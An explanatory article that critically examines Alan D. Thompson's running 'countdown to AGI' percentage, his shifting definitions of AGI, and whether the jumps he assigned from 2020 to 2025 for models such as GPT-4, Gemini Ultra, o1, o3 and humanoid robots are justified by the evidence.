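# Alan D. Thompson's Conservative Countdown to AGI: Definition, Milestones and Percentage History

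## What the countdown is and how Thompson defines AGI

*Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* is a web page on which Alan D. Thompson, an Australian commentator on artificial intelligence, scores the world's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a running percentage. AGI has no agreed definition. Thompson's main wording defines it as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, and 100% means that such a machine exists. He began the count in 2020 and explains each figure in a dated log of events, mostly new AI models and robots. In the log, the count was at 30% in November 2020, with the language model GPT-3. It was at 39% at the end of 2022, 64% at the end of 2023, 88% at the end of 2024 and 96% at the end of 2025, and it reached 99% in September 2026.

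Thompson came to AI from the study of gifted children. In his own biography, *AI Consultant*, he dates his first chatbot to 1991 and lists a degree in computer science, AI and psychology. He then coordinated work with gifted families for Australian Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, and chaired Mensa International's committee on gifted families for two terms. He left Mensa after its Australian journal published his article "The new irrelevance of intelligence" in 2020, and returned to AI just as OpenAI released GPT-3. His first project was Leta AI, a video series that paired GPT-3 with a humanlike avatar. The countdown reflects his earlier career in its use of IQ and school-test scores as yardsticks.

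He also sells a newsletter, The Memo, which prints the current count in the header of each edition. He claims that Microsoft, Apple and the US government refer to his work, that a G7 document drew on his GPT-5 paper, and that The Memo has more than 10,000 subscribers in 147 countries. Thompson (2026), in *The Memo*, puts the number of "full subscribers" above 10,000, although the newsletter's *About Alan* refers to "hundreds of paid subscribers". The latter text is undated, so growth may explain the gap. More importantly, he is not a neutral observer. Thompson (2024), in *How I’m preparing for AGI and ASI*, calls tracking AI milestones his full-time "job" and cites the arrival of AGI as a reason not to buy a house. The word "conservative" in the countdown's title is his own description.

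### How to read the log

Each entry in the log has a date followed by either a percentage or the word INFO. The percentage is the countdown's level after the event, so subtracting the previous percentage shows how much Thompson thought the event added.

In March 2023, for instance, he entered PaLM-E, a Google model for controlling robots, at 42%. The next entry, from the same month, raised the count to 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Other entries repeat the current level. When Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Thompson listed its benchmark scores and judged it the new state of the art, but left the count at 94%. He wrote that he would not move it before further "average human-like capabilities", and gave embodiment in Tesla's Optimus robot as an example. Embodiment means that an AI system can sense and act in the physical world through a robot body. INFO entries have no percentage.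 One is the Stargate Project of January 2025, a plan to spend half a trillion dollars on AI data centres in the United States.

The INFO label does not reliably separate capabilities from other news, such as spending plans. Thompson applied it to a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which is clearly a capability. Yet he gave a percentage to his own Declaration on AI Consciousness, a document about the rights of AI systems. That entry, from April 2024, is marked 72%, the same as the one before it. Only a change in the percentage shows that he thought AGI had come closer.

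Thompson publishes no formula or weights for the percentage on the countdown page, in his 2024 essay or in the free parts of The Memo. The entries at the bottom of the log give some idea of his method. All the foundational research, from the first mathematical models of neurons through Alan Turing to Marvin Minsky, takes the count from 0 to 10%. The Transformer, the network design that Google published in 2017 and that modern language models are built on, brings it to 20%, and GPT-3 brings it to 30%. Because three such different developments each add exactly ten points, the steps look like judgements of importance, the first two made in hindsight, and nothing suggests that they are based on measurements.

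Thompson tracks artificial superintelligence (ASI), the stage he places after AGI, with a checklist of fifty items. The Memo of 24 May 2026 raises the ASI count in its header from 0/50 to 2/50 and names the two items, both in mathematics, so a sceptic can look them up and dispute them. The line above that count reads "AGI: 97%", but there is no corresponding checklist for the AGI percentage.

### Later changes to the log

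Because no formula produces the percentages, the log's value depends on Thompson recording them honestly and not altering them later. Stored copies of the page from March 2025, August 2026 and November 2026 give the same percentage for every entry that appears in all three. Earlier newsletter headers also match the log, with 72% in *The Memo* of 1 May 2024 and 74% in *The Memo* of 11 June 2024.

The entries have changed a little over time. In March 2025, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* still had an INFO entry from November 2023 about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI system for mathematics that had set off talk of AGI. Thompson thought the rumour was probably a "furphy", Australian slang for a false story. By August 2026 the entry was gone, with no note of its removal. Later copies also have a December 2024 entry, at 88%, for a smell-analysing app from Scentience.ai. The March 2025 copy lacks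 this entry, so Thompson added it at least three months after the date it bears. He has also corrected errors, such as changing "Ability Robotics" to the company's real name, Agility Robotics.

A less trivial, older revision is to the entry for GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of May 2024. It was already marked "Amended" in March 2025, and the amended note concerns how much the model should count for, so Thompson may have revised a figure. If so, he probably did it within weeks, since the newsletter of 11 June 2024 already gave the 74% that the log lists for GPT-4o. Deleting a remark about a rumour makes the log less transparent, but its percentages look sound from spring 2024 onwards.

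In the March 2025 copy, the large figure at the top of the page is 63%, but the newest percentage in the log is 92%. The summer 2026 copy shows only a percent sign at the top of the page, which suggests an animated counter that the copying software captured mid-count or missed. The log is more reliable, and the newsletter headers match it wherever the two overlap.

### Three wordings of AGI

Thompson gives three definitions of AGI on the same page, and they set different standards. The main one is a machine "that performs at the level of an average (median) human". The second, which he describes as slightly stricter, is a machine that understands the world at least as well as "any human, in practically every field" and can also interact with it through a body. The third, a short version, is "as good or better than a human in every aspect". The technology news site Next Big Future included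 all three in a report from late 2023, when the countdown stood at 56%, so the inconsistency dates back at least that far.

| Wording | Whom the machine must match | How widely | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main definition of AGI | The median person | Left open | Left open |
| "Stricter" definition of AGI | Any person | Practically every field | Required |
| Short version of AGI | "A human" | Every aspect | Implied |
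| ASI | An expert | Practically any field | Left open |

The median person cannot read X-rays, so a machine that knew nothing of radiology could still be AGI under the main definition. Under the second, it would have to understand X-rays as well as any human, including the best radiologist alive, and meet the same standard in tax law, plumbing and practically everything else. Thompson's ASI only has to perform like an expert in practically any field. Read literally, the second definition of AGI is therefore very close to his definition of ASI. It may even be stricter, since it requires a body and the best person in a field is better than a typical expert.

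By "any human", Thompson may mean any ordinary human, in which case the second wording only adds a body to the first. That fits his remark that the second is only slightly stricter. It also fits his October 2025 criticism of a rival definition for aiming too high, where he wrote that "AGI has always been about median capabilities" and that expert performance belongs to ASI. But read in the usual way, his own second wording also requires expert performance.

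The short version has different flaws. It doesn't specify which human the machine must equal, and it omits the word "practically", so a single shortfall in any respect would disqualify a machine. Someone could use the phrase "every aspect" to withhold the last point of the count forever.

Thompson mostly uses the median person as his standard, and it is sensible to hold him to it, but he does not always score by it. In March 2025 he raised the count from 90% to 91% because a research paper written by AI had passed peer review. Very few people could write such a paper. Results like this are evidence of progress towards the second wording, or towards ASI, but only weak evidence about whether a machine can do what an average person does.

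### Why the definition includes a body

Thompson requires AGI to have a body, though he acknowledges that some routes to AGI bypass robotics. Many other people use the term for a mind that could run in a data centre. Thompson prints an objection from a reader who thinks requiring a body is a mistake. The reader points out that Stephen Hawking spent most of his career unable to move, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. A cure that let him move again would not have made him any cleverer. The reader argues that putting GPT-4 into a robot would likewise make it more useful but no smarter.

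The first of Thompson's three replies is that people disagree about what intelligence is, and that it may include the ability "to deal with new or trying situations". But Hawking dealt with trying physical situations with little use of his body, relying on a wheelchair, a speech synthesiser and people who acted on his instructions. The definition Thompson borrows also lists alternatives, "to learn or understand or to deal with" such situations, so a system with no body could satisfy it by learning. The reply shows only that a bodiless machine cannot do certain things by itself, which the reader had already granted by saying that a robot body adds utility.

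The second reply is better. Hawking had more than two decades of normal movement and a full set of senses before motor neurone disease took hold. Thompson asks whether Hawking could have made his discoveries in physics without ever having fallen over, moved a pen across paper or played with models made of balls. If a mind needs such experience to gain its understanding, Hawking's case does not show that a machine that never had a body could do the same. But Thompson only asks the question, and Hawking's life cannot answer it, because we cannot know what he would have achieved without those early years. Even if Thompson is right, it would follow only that an AI needs physical experience at some stage of its training, perhaps through a robot or a good simulation, not that the finished system must have working hands, as the countdown requires.

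Lastly, Thompson appeals to his old profession. He writes that all the major IQ tests for people under 18 have them handle objects such as blocks, toys and cards, and he cites the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests for children. If so, the test designers found object handling a convenient way to assess a child's abilities. Their practice can't settle the point in dispute, which is whether the hands are part of the intelligence or only the means by which the child gives the answer. Tests for children are also an odd choice of evidence when the standard is an average adult.

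The reader is right about intelligence, but that doesn't undermine Thompson's main definition, which concerns how a machine *performs*. Average people carry shopping and cook dinner, and a machine that can do neither does not perform at their level, however well it reasons. On that view, requiring a body is a defensible choice about what to count, although it has the awkward consequence that Hawking in his later years would have failed the physical half of the test. The choice also has a large effect on the percentage. By May 2026 Thompson was crediting AI with two superhuman achievements in mathematics while still holding back three points for average physical ability.

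### The median human and the three thresholds

Thompson illustrates "average" with the example of a 30-year-old woman in India who works as a product manager, or in agriculture or medicine. He turns her abilities into a fifteen-row checklist with columns for successive generations of AI from GPT-4 onwards.

Seven rows are cognitive. The machine should be able to work as a product manager, speak two languages, read the 700 books that the median human reads in her lifetime and hold about seven items in working memory. It should have an average IQ of around 100 and an average score of about 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college admission test. It should also be truthful, without "confabulation or hallucination". The next six rows cover sight, hearing, taste, touch, smell and proprioception (the awareness of where one's body parts are). The final two are physical tasks. The machine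 must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, both autonomously and without pre-programming. Thompson adds that the machine need not be able to build a house, because the median human cannot.

Some items on the list are more demanding than others. An SAT score of 1050 is about average for people who sit the SAT, mostly American teenagers thinking of college, so it is a poor guide to the average human. By Thompson's account, the test scores were easy to reach. In an interview with the speakers' agency ICMI (2025), he put GPT-4's verbal IQ at 152 and said that models were passing 1400 on new SAT papers. The truthfulness row sets a standard that no median human meets, since ordinary people often misremember and make things up. The list also omits much of average life, such as looking after a child or driving to work.

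Nor does the checklist explain the percentage. Fifteen equal rows would be worth between six and seven points each, whereas the log often moves by one point at a time, and for events that match no row. The closest thing to fixed marks on the scale is a separate list of three thresholds, which Thompson attaches to approximate percentages:

- **Around 50%:** the AI is helpful, honest and harmless, in the phrase of the AI company Anthropic, with the stress on truthfulness and on grounding its answers in fact.
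- **Around 60%:** a large language model backs a physical body, and the resulting system is autonomous and can move about and manipulate things.
- **Around 80%:** the AI passes the coffee test of Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, by walking into a strange house, finding what it needs and making a cup of coffee from scratch.

Thompson committed to at least the second of these in advance. In his entry for GPT-4, at 48%, he warned that "this countdown requires physical embodiment to get to 60%". Such commitments give outsiders the best way to test the count, because they set a condition for passing a certain percentage, and the entries from 2023 and 2024 show whether Thompson waited until it was met.

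Some of the three milestones are much easier to check than others. For the first, Thompson names no benchmark or acceptable rate of error, and cites only a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The second, a robot with a language model behind it, is easier to recognise, although "can move and manipulate" might describe anything from a laboratory arm to a household servant. The coffee test is the most definite of the three, but he does not say how many unfamiliar houses the robot must enter or how often it may fail. He sets no further threshold above 80%, so the main fixed target left for the last fifth of the scale is the other physical task on the checklist, assembling flat-pack furniture.

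## From 30% to 64%: the jumps of 2020 to 2023

Thompson assigned the first two values, 10% and 20%, in hindsight. The 30% entry, for GPT-3, is dated November 2020, six months after OpenAI announced the model. His stated reason was the opinion of Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open-source research group EleutherAI, that GPT-3 already was AGI. The count rose to 31% in June 2021 for Google's use of AI to design circuits for its TPUv4 chips. It is unclear whether Thompson chose 30% and 31% at the time or filled them in later. By the end of 2023 the count had risen another 33 points to 64%, with 22 of those points coming from four events.

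### Gato

In May 2022 Thompson raised the count from 31% to 39%, its largest increase since GPT-3, because of Gato, an agent from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He called Gato "the first generalist agent" and quoted DeepMind's list of its abilities, which included playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into a single kind of sequence, and trained one Transformer, Gato, to predict what came next. Gato learned its control skills mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs. It used the same 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) for all 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored at least half as well as the specialist, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero.

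This breadth was new and fits a definition of AGI that requires generality and a body, but Gato's level of performance fits it less well. The "expert" in the comparison was another program, so reaching half its score is weak evidence of how Gato compares with an average person. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but Reed and colleagues described its dialogue as "rudimentary", and its replies were often factually wrong.

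Its physical abilities were also narrow. Of the 596 control tasks in the training data, only one used a real robot, which had to put a red block on a blue one within 20 seconds. When the blocks had unfamiliar shapes, the arm succeeded 24.5% of the time with one set and 66.5% with another. A person could stack blue on green instead just by being told to, but it needed further training on 500 human demonstrations, after which it succeeded 60% of the time.

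Opinions differed on how much of an advance Gato was. In the LessWrong discussion *gato as the dawn of early agi*, one commenter wrote that Gato was about what they had expected from past progress, although they also thought people should already have been alarmed about AGI. In 2025, the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid that ran all its behaviours on one set of network weights. Thompson then defended the jump by remarking that Gato had been doing some of this nearly three years earlier.

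But he did not give later generalist agents similar increases. In June 2023 he logged RoboCat, another DeepMind agent, and left the countdown at 50%. *RoboCat* (2023) reports tests of a single agent on 141 variations of its training tasks, in simulation and on real robot arms. That was closer to physical work than most of what Gato did, so he seems to have given Gato eight points mainly for being first.

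### GPT-4 and the small steps around it

The count then did not change until February 2023. Thompson made no entry for the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but he gave two points to Microsoft's experiments with ChatGPT in robots. He added one more for PaLM-E, which could plan a robot's longer tasks from images and text. In March, he raised the count from 42% to 48% for GPT-4.

For GPT-4, Thompson relied on researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, who wrote that the model could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. He added that they had deleted their paper's original title, "First Contact With an AGI System". He quoted neither their definition of AGI nor any test result. Leahy's remark about GPT-3, taken literally, would have ended the countdown in 2020, but Thompson set it at 30%. He set it at 48% based on the Microsoft researchers' more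 guarded assessment, and he did not explain how he derived either figure.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides better evidence. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Its two SAT scores add up to 1410, compared with 1260 for GPT-3.5. Matching Thompson's median human takes only about 1050, so GPT-3.5 had already met that requirement on his checklist. Some other gains matter more for his definition, such as the rise in accuracy from 85.5% to 95.3% on multiple-choice questions about everyday events.

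Even so, GPT-4 lacked abilities that average people have. OpenAI warned that it made up facts, did not learn from experience and was less capable than humans "in many real-world scenarios". It could accept images but produced only text. Thompson added six points for a broad improvement, but much of it was above the level of the average person.

A rival definition of AGI, in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, compares models with "a well-educated human adult" in ten areas of cognition. According to Thompson, GPT-4 scores 27% under that definition, compared with 48% under his own. The higher human standard helps to explain the lower score. But the rival definition also leaves out physical ability, which should have helped a model with no body, so Thompson's 48% looks generous.

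Between April and October 2023 the count rose from 48% to 56%, mostly one point at a time, for advances such as longer inputs and better prompts. The largest step, from 52% to 54% in July, was for RT-2, a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. Thompson noted that it had doubled performance in unfamiliar scenarios to 62%, and called it progress towards the coffee test.

In a press release of 25 October 2023, Thompson declared that "Artificial general intelligence is here" and accused leaders who failed to endorse it of negligence. This contradicted his own countdown, which had only just passed 50%.

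### Gemini Ultra

In December 2023 Thompson raised the count from 56% to 61%, mainly because Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. It was the first language model to pass 90%. Thompson put average humans at 34.5%, which he labelled "AGI", and human experts at 89.8%, which he labelled "ASI". By those labels, Gemini Ultra's score counted as ASI. GPT-3.5 had already scored 70%, twice the average human's score.

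Thompson also compared Gemini's 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4's score came from the common "5-shot" format, where the prompt contains five worked examples and the model answers once. For its headline figure, Google's *Gemini* (2023) had the model reason through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. Otherwise, it used the answer the model rated most likely without any written reasoning.

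| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the fallback rule | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini under the ordinary method but lower under the elaborate one. Using 32 reasoned answers alone raised Gemini's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and adding the fallback rule raised it to 90.0%. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model, so GPT-4 had a fair chance to benefit too. The 90.04% is a real result, but it measures Gemini together with a voting procedure, which Thompson did not mention. It does not show that Gemini knew more than GPT-4 when each had one attempt.

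His other reason, that Gemini could take in images, audio and video as well as text, fits his definition better because average people see and hear. Google reported record results on all 20 of the image, video and speech benchmarks it tried, and Thompson ticks the hearing row of his checklist for Gemini but not for GPT-4. The five-point increase would have been easier to justify if he had based it on this reason alone. He did not explain how much of it came from these abilities and how much from the exam.

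### FunSearch

Thompson made the last jump of 2023, from 61% to 64%, because DeepMind's FunSearch had made progress on the cap set problem in mathematics. He quoted the company's head of AI for science, who called the result the first genuine new scientific discovery by a large language model.

The problem is to choose as many points as possible, each with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, so that no three lie on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Formally, no three chosen points may add up to zero modulo 3. On a three-by-three grid, the answer is four. Each extra coordinate adds a dimension, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

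In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that builds a set one point at a time, and left open the rule for choosing the next point. They had a language model called Codey write many versions of that rule, rather than asking it for the answer directly. An ordinary program ran each version and scored it by the size of the set it produced, and the best versions went back into the prompt for Codey to improve.

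In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, though only four of 140 runs found one that size. The team also raised the lower bound on how quickly the largest sets grow as dimensions are added. If their size grows roughly as *Cⁿ* in *n* dimensions, *C* is now known to be at least 2.2202, where the previous bound was 2.2180. The known upper bound is 2.756. The researchers contributed to this second result by noticing a symmetry in one of the programs and restricting the search to sets that shared it.

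The discovery was real, but Thompson's summary, that language models "can now produce new maths discoveries", omits much of how it was made. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the model used little context about the problem and mainly supplied varied programs with an occasional good idea. The scoring program filtered out the bad programs. The method also needs a quick way to score partial success, so the team considered theorem proving outside its scope.

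Thompson suggested that FunSearch had beaten the mathematician Terence Tao's forecast that AI would be a trustworthy co-author by 2026. But FunSearch could not attempt proofs, so it was far from being such a co-author.

FunSearch also fits the main definition of AGI less well than the other three, because the median human makes no mathematical discoveries. Thompson later began recording such results on his ASI checklist, and under that practice FunSearch would probably have added nothing to the AGI count.

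### Passing 50% without truthfulness

Thompson's threshold for around 50% is based on truthfulness. The count reached 50% in June 2023 with a Harvard method called inference-time intervention. The researchers found the parts of a model whose activity best separated true statements from false ones, then shifted that activity in the truthful direction while the model wrote its answer.

A technique for making models more truthful is relevant to the condition, but it does not show that models have become truthful. A month later Thompson raised the count from 51% to 52% because Anthropic's Claude 2 was "More HHH", his shorthand for helpful, honest and harmless. It had scored 0.69 on a test of truthfulness, against 0.60 for GPT-4. So he was still crediting progress towards the condition after the count had passed it. He marks truthfulness as failed in every column of his checklist up to 2025, and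 he declared it met only in October 2026, with the count at 99%.

The word "around" allows some leeway, but not 49 points. Thompson may have written this threshold after June 2023. If so, he broke no advance commitment, but the threshold would still be inaccurate because the count had already passed it with the condition unmet. Thompson cites Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations in support, but that forecast was for 2025, and the count reached 50% well before then.

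### Passing 60% without a body

Thompson's move past 60% is harder to defend, because he had warned in his GPT-4 entry that the count needed physical embodiment to reach that level. Nine months later he raised it from 56% to 61% for Gemini Ultra, which has no body. He logged Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus Gen 2 the same month, also at 61%, so it added nothing to the count. That may have been the right score, since the threshold requires a robot with a large language model behind it and Thompson did not describe Optimus's software.

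He could reply that embodiment had to exist before the count reached 60%, but that the final point did not have to come from a robot. By December 2023 the log included several robots driven by language models, among them RT-2 and a version of Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot that used ChatGPT. In July, in his newsletter issue *FOR IMMEDIATE RELEASE* (2023), he covered KnowNo, a method that lets robots with language-model planners ask for help when they are unsure, and wondered whether robots needed a section of their own. RT-2 could arguably "move and manipulate", as the threshold requires, and the threshold was approximate.

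This is a reasonable defence, but language models were already directing robots when Thompson issued the warning. The entry just before it is for PaLM-E, short for "PaLM-Embodied". He still wrote that language models were "not embodied", so he must have wanted something more than PaLM-E. RT-2 may have provided it, but he never recorded that it had. His checklist points to a later date, because the 2023 column, headed "Gemini", has only dashes for the coffee and furniture tasks, and the 2024 column is headed "LLM + Robot".

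Robots accounted for only seven of the 25 points Thompson added in 2023, while GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and FunSearch together accounted for 14. If he had held the count at 59% until he could name a robot that met his condition, it would have ended the year five points lower.

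## From 64% to 96%: the jumps of 2024 and 2025

The count rose by 24 points in 2024 and by eight in 2025, and Thompson changed what he awarded points for between the two years. In 2024, he gave 13 points for three OpenAI models (the video generator Sora and the reasoning models o1 and o3) and only two for robots. In 2025, he gave six of the eight points for robots.

### Sora and GPT-4o

In February 2024 Thompson raised the count from 66% to 70% for Sora, which generates video from text, images or other video. He wrote that Sora can "understand and simulate the physical world in motion" and "solve problems that require real-world interaction". Both phrases come from OpenAI's announcement, where they describe aims rather than existing abilities. OpenAI wrote that it was "teaching AI" to do the first, "with the goal of" training models that help people with the second. It also warned that Sora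 might get the physics of a complex scene wrong, for example by showing someone bite into a cookie without leaving a bite mark.

A model of the physical world would be relevant to Thompson's definition, since average people can predict how a cup will fall and a household robot needs to do the same. But he gave much less to models designed for this purpose, which makes the four points for Sora look excessive. Meta's V-JEPA, a "physical world model" from the same month, left the count at 65%. In December, DeepMind's Genie 2, which generates virtual worlds for training AI agents, added one point.

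In May 2024, Thompson raised the count from 73% to 74% for GPT-4o, a single model that handles text, images and sound. Earlier that month, he had also added one point for a robot dog that learned, with GPT-4's help, to balance on a yoga ball. In the amended entry for GPT-4o, he says he based his assessment on the model's new functions and its score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, which together amount to "a minor update". He did not keep the earlier wording, so it is unclear whether he originally gave the model one point.

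Either way, one point seems about right. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* scores the model 128 on the research institute's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the model OpenAI released a month earlier. GPT-4o solved 51% of the hardest problems in a standard set of competition math, and the earlier model solved 47%.

### o1 and Thompson's own test questions

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. Within a few hours, Thompson told his subscribers that the count had gone from 76% to 81%. No other event in 2024 or 2025 added as much. Financial Sense quoted him as saying that o1 had brought AI into "the proto-AGI phase".

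Earlier models started answering straight away, but o1 first works through a chain of reasoning, sometimes for 20 or 30 seconds. In Thompson's (2024) simple description of the training, the model writes many chains of reasoning for a problem, the training process checks which ones reach good answers, and the model learns to favour the steps that led there.

Thompson's first reason for the five points was that o1 got full marks on his ALPrompts. He writes these questions to be hard for the newest models, produces a new edition every six months, and scores each model out of five. No earlier model had scored more than 2/5 on the edition for the second half of 2024, and he had expected it to last a long time. He wrote that he would be "re-evaluating my life's work".

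But the score is weak evidence about AGI, because full marks show only that a model can answer one set of questions, and Thompson can always write a harder set. He also marks the answers and decides how much the result adds to the countdown, and he gives no score for an average person. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 5/5 on the previous edition in June 2024, and he added one point to the countdown for it. Five months after o1, xAI's Grok 3 scored 1/5 on the next edition.

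His second reason was that o1 had reached the ceilings of the major benchmarks, with "nowhere left to go at the top". Benchmarks have ceilings because some of their official answers are wrong or disputed, so even a perfect model would lose marks. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test that is hard even for people with PhDs. Thompson put its ceiling at 74%, and o1 scored 78.3%. However, the 74% is for GPQA Extended, the full set of questions, and o1's score is for GPQA Diamond, a smaller set its makers selected for quality.

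Models could also still improve on GPQA Diamond, since o3 scored 87.7% three months later. Thompson evidently had no firm idea where the ceiling was. In *The sky is steadfast*, Thompson (2024) then put it at about 90%, although his footnote still cited 74%. A year later, in *The sky is supernatural*, Thompson (2025) put it at about 80% and reported in the same line that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 93.8%.

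Even so, o1 was a real advance. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. The mathematician Terence Tao compared using o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and thought earlier models were closer to an incompetent one.

But much of this advance was above the level of the average person. For example, Thompson cites o1's score of 76 out of 76 on a new Dutch high school maths exam. GPT-4o had already scored above 60, while Dutch students averaged about 41. A better argument would have been that average people can stop and think before they answer, and that o1 was the first major model to do so.

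That argument has limits too. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested o1 and asked whether more thinking time would be enough to reach AGI. Its answer was "Not quite". One researcher had already reached 43% on its puzzles with GPT-4o by generating 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checking them against the examples. Brute-force search also improves steadily with more computing power, so a rising score does not by itself show that a model reasons as people do.

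### Coffee in a strange house

The points for o1 took the count past 80%, the level for which Thompson had made the coffee test a condition. o1 has no body, so it cannot take the test. In the same month, though, Thompson logged a robot that may have passed it. He wrote that NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, had walked into an unfamiliar house and made filter coffee from scratch, and he called this "the Woz AGI test". But he put a question mark after the part about navigating the available tools, and he filed the report as an INFO entry, which added nothing to the count.

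Thompson should have raised the count to 80% for NEO if it passed the test, and otherwise stopped short of 80% when o1 came out a few days later. His question mark suggests he had doubts, and he does not say whether NEO acted by itself or under remote control. His checklist is clearer, since it marks the coffee task as failed for both 2024 and 2025. He did not declare the test passed until September 2026.

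By Thompson's own assessment, the countdown stayed above the threshold for two years before any robot met the condition. In that time it rose to 98%, which is too high to count as "around 80%".

### o3

Thompson raised the count from 84% to 88% in December 2024, based on o3 scores that OpenAI announced four months before the model's public release. Besides the GPQA result, he cited 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems. He quoted the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers, who said the problems "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Their difficulty makes o3's score impressive, but it also means FrontierMath is useless for telling whether a machine has reached the level of the median human.

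Thompson compares both reasoning models with people in a table, from which these rows come:

| Test | Human comparison | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 34.0%, people with PhDs in other subjects | 78.3% | 87.7% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 33.3%, students who qualified for it | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| FrontierMath | 0.0%, Thompson's estimate | 2.0% | 25.2% |
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 47.8%, average on first attempt | 32.0% | 87.5% |

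ARC-AGI is the only one of these tests on which o1 scored below people and o3 scored above them, so it is the best evidence in the table that o3 had gained an ability that average people already had. Thompson set it aside in the log, writing that it "fails to capture the essential dynamics of AI performance". He relied instead on tests on which o1 had already scored well above the average human, or that hardly any human can do.

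Later tests of the released model gave weaker results. ARC Prize made a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which ordinary people average 60%. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the released o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting, and at the high setting it timed out or failed to respond on most tasks. The makers of FrontierMath also tested the released model, and it scored about 10%, although their set-up and some of their problems differed from OpenAI's.

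When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Thompson filed it as an INFO entry because the countdown had "already documented" it at 88%. This sensibly avoided counting the model twice. But he had given the four points before outsiders could use o3, and he did not revisit them when new results came in, though he had apparently done so for GPT-4o.

The log also compares AI with people at ordinary computer use. In January 2025, when the countdown stood at 88%, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks. Operator completed 38.1% of the tasks in the OSWorld test, only about half the 72.4% that people completed.

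### The turn to robots

At the end of 2024, Thompson expected the agents and humanoids of 2025 to "reveal" AGI. In February 2025, commenting on Meta's plans for humanoid robots, he wrote that the count would reach 100% as soon as such a combination of multimodal models and humanoid bodies "comes to life".

Later that month Figure showed something close to it. Its Helix system uses a language model of 7 billion parameters to interpret what the robot sees and hears, and a much smaller network to control its movements. The robots could pick up unfamiliar objects, use drawers and refrigerators, and work together, without special training for each task. Thompson raised the count from 88% to 90%, though his own remark, taken literally, might have required him to raise it to 100%.

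In March he added a point for Gemini Robotics, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 that controls robots. In the demonstration he quoted, someone asked a robot to "slam dunk" a toy basketball. The robot had never seen the ball or the hoop, but it used the language model's information about basketball to work out the task. This one success is a good example of how a language model can help a robot, but it does not show how often the robot would fail.

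The two points for 1X's NEO in April, which took the count from 92% to 94%, rest on less evidence. Thompson linked to a video of NEO working autonomously in a home and quoted Eric Jang, the company's vice president of AI. Jang said that homes are a rich source of training data, that NEO was "a lot more reliable now" and that he expected steep progress in 2025. Thompson listed no tasks and gave no success rate. NEO had earned no points for making coffee in an unfamiliar house, so the two points here are odd unless Thompson awarded them because it now worked without a human operator.

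Gemini Robotics 1.5, which took the count from 94% to 95% in September 2025, has firmer evidence behind it. One of its two models plans a job, checks progress and passes each step in plain language to the other, which moves the robot. Google found that the humanoid Apollo could do tasks taught only to ALOHA 2, a robot with two arms, and vice versa. One would hope to see this transfer between bodies in a general system, and it is similar to a person using the same skill with unfamiliar tools.

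In a later report, Thompson gave Gemini Robotics 1.5 a success rate of 95% "in tested tasks", but he did not say which tasks. By his own account, AI wrote about 60% of that report. He never compared the robot in any of the four steps with an average person doing the same job. All four steps concern abilities that his definition requires, so they belong in the countdown more clearly than o3's mathematics does. But the evidence for them is mostly company demonstrations, which can't show whether a robot is as reliable as a person.

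### An AI-written paper and a model that keeps learning

The other two points of 2025 came from outside robotics. One was for the AI-written paper that passed peer review in March and took the count to 91%. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, came up with the hypothesis, ran the experiments and wrote the whole manuscript. Thompson described the paper as "accepted for scientific publication", which overstates the result. Sakana had submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the workshop's standard is lower than the main conference's. The reviewers accepted one, which Sakana withdrew before publication, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

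It was still a notable achievement, and Thompson later listed the paper first in a table of discoveries for his superintelligence checklist. He has therefore used it as evidence both that AI was approaching average human ability and that it was surpassing human ability.

In November 2025 he raised the count from 95% to 96% for Nested Learning, a Google method for building models that keep learning after training. Most language models can use what a user tells them during a conversation, but their parameters don't change once training ends. Google's test model, Hope, has memory components that update at different speeds, and it can modify the way it learns. It did better than standard Transformers at language modelling and reasoning tasks.

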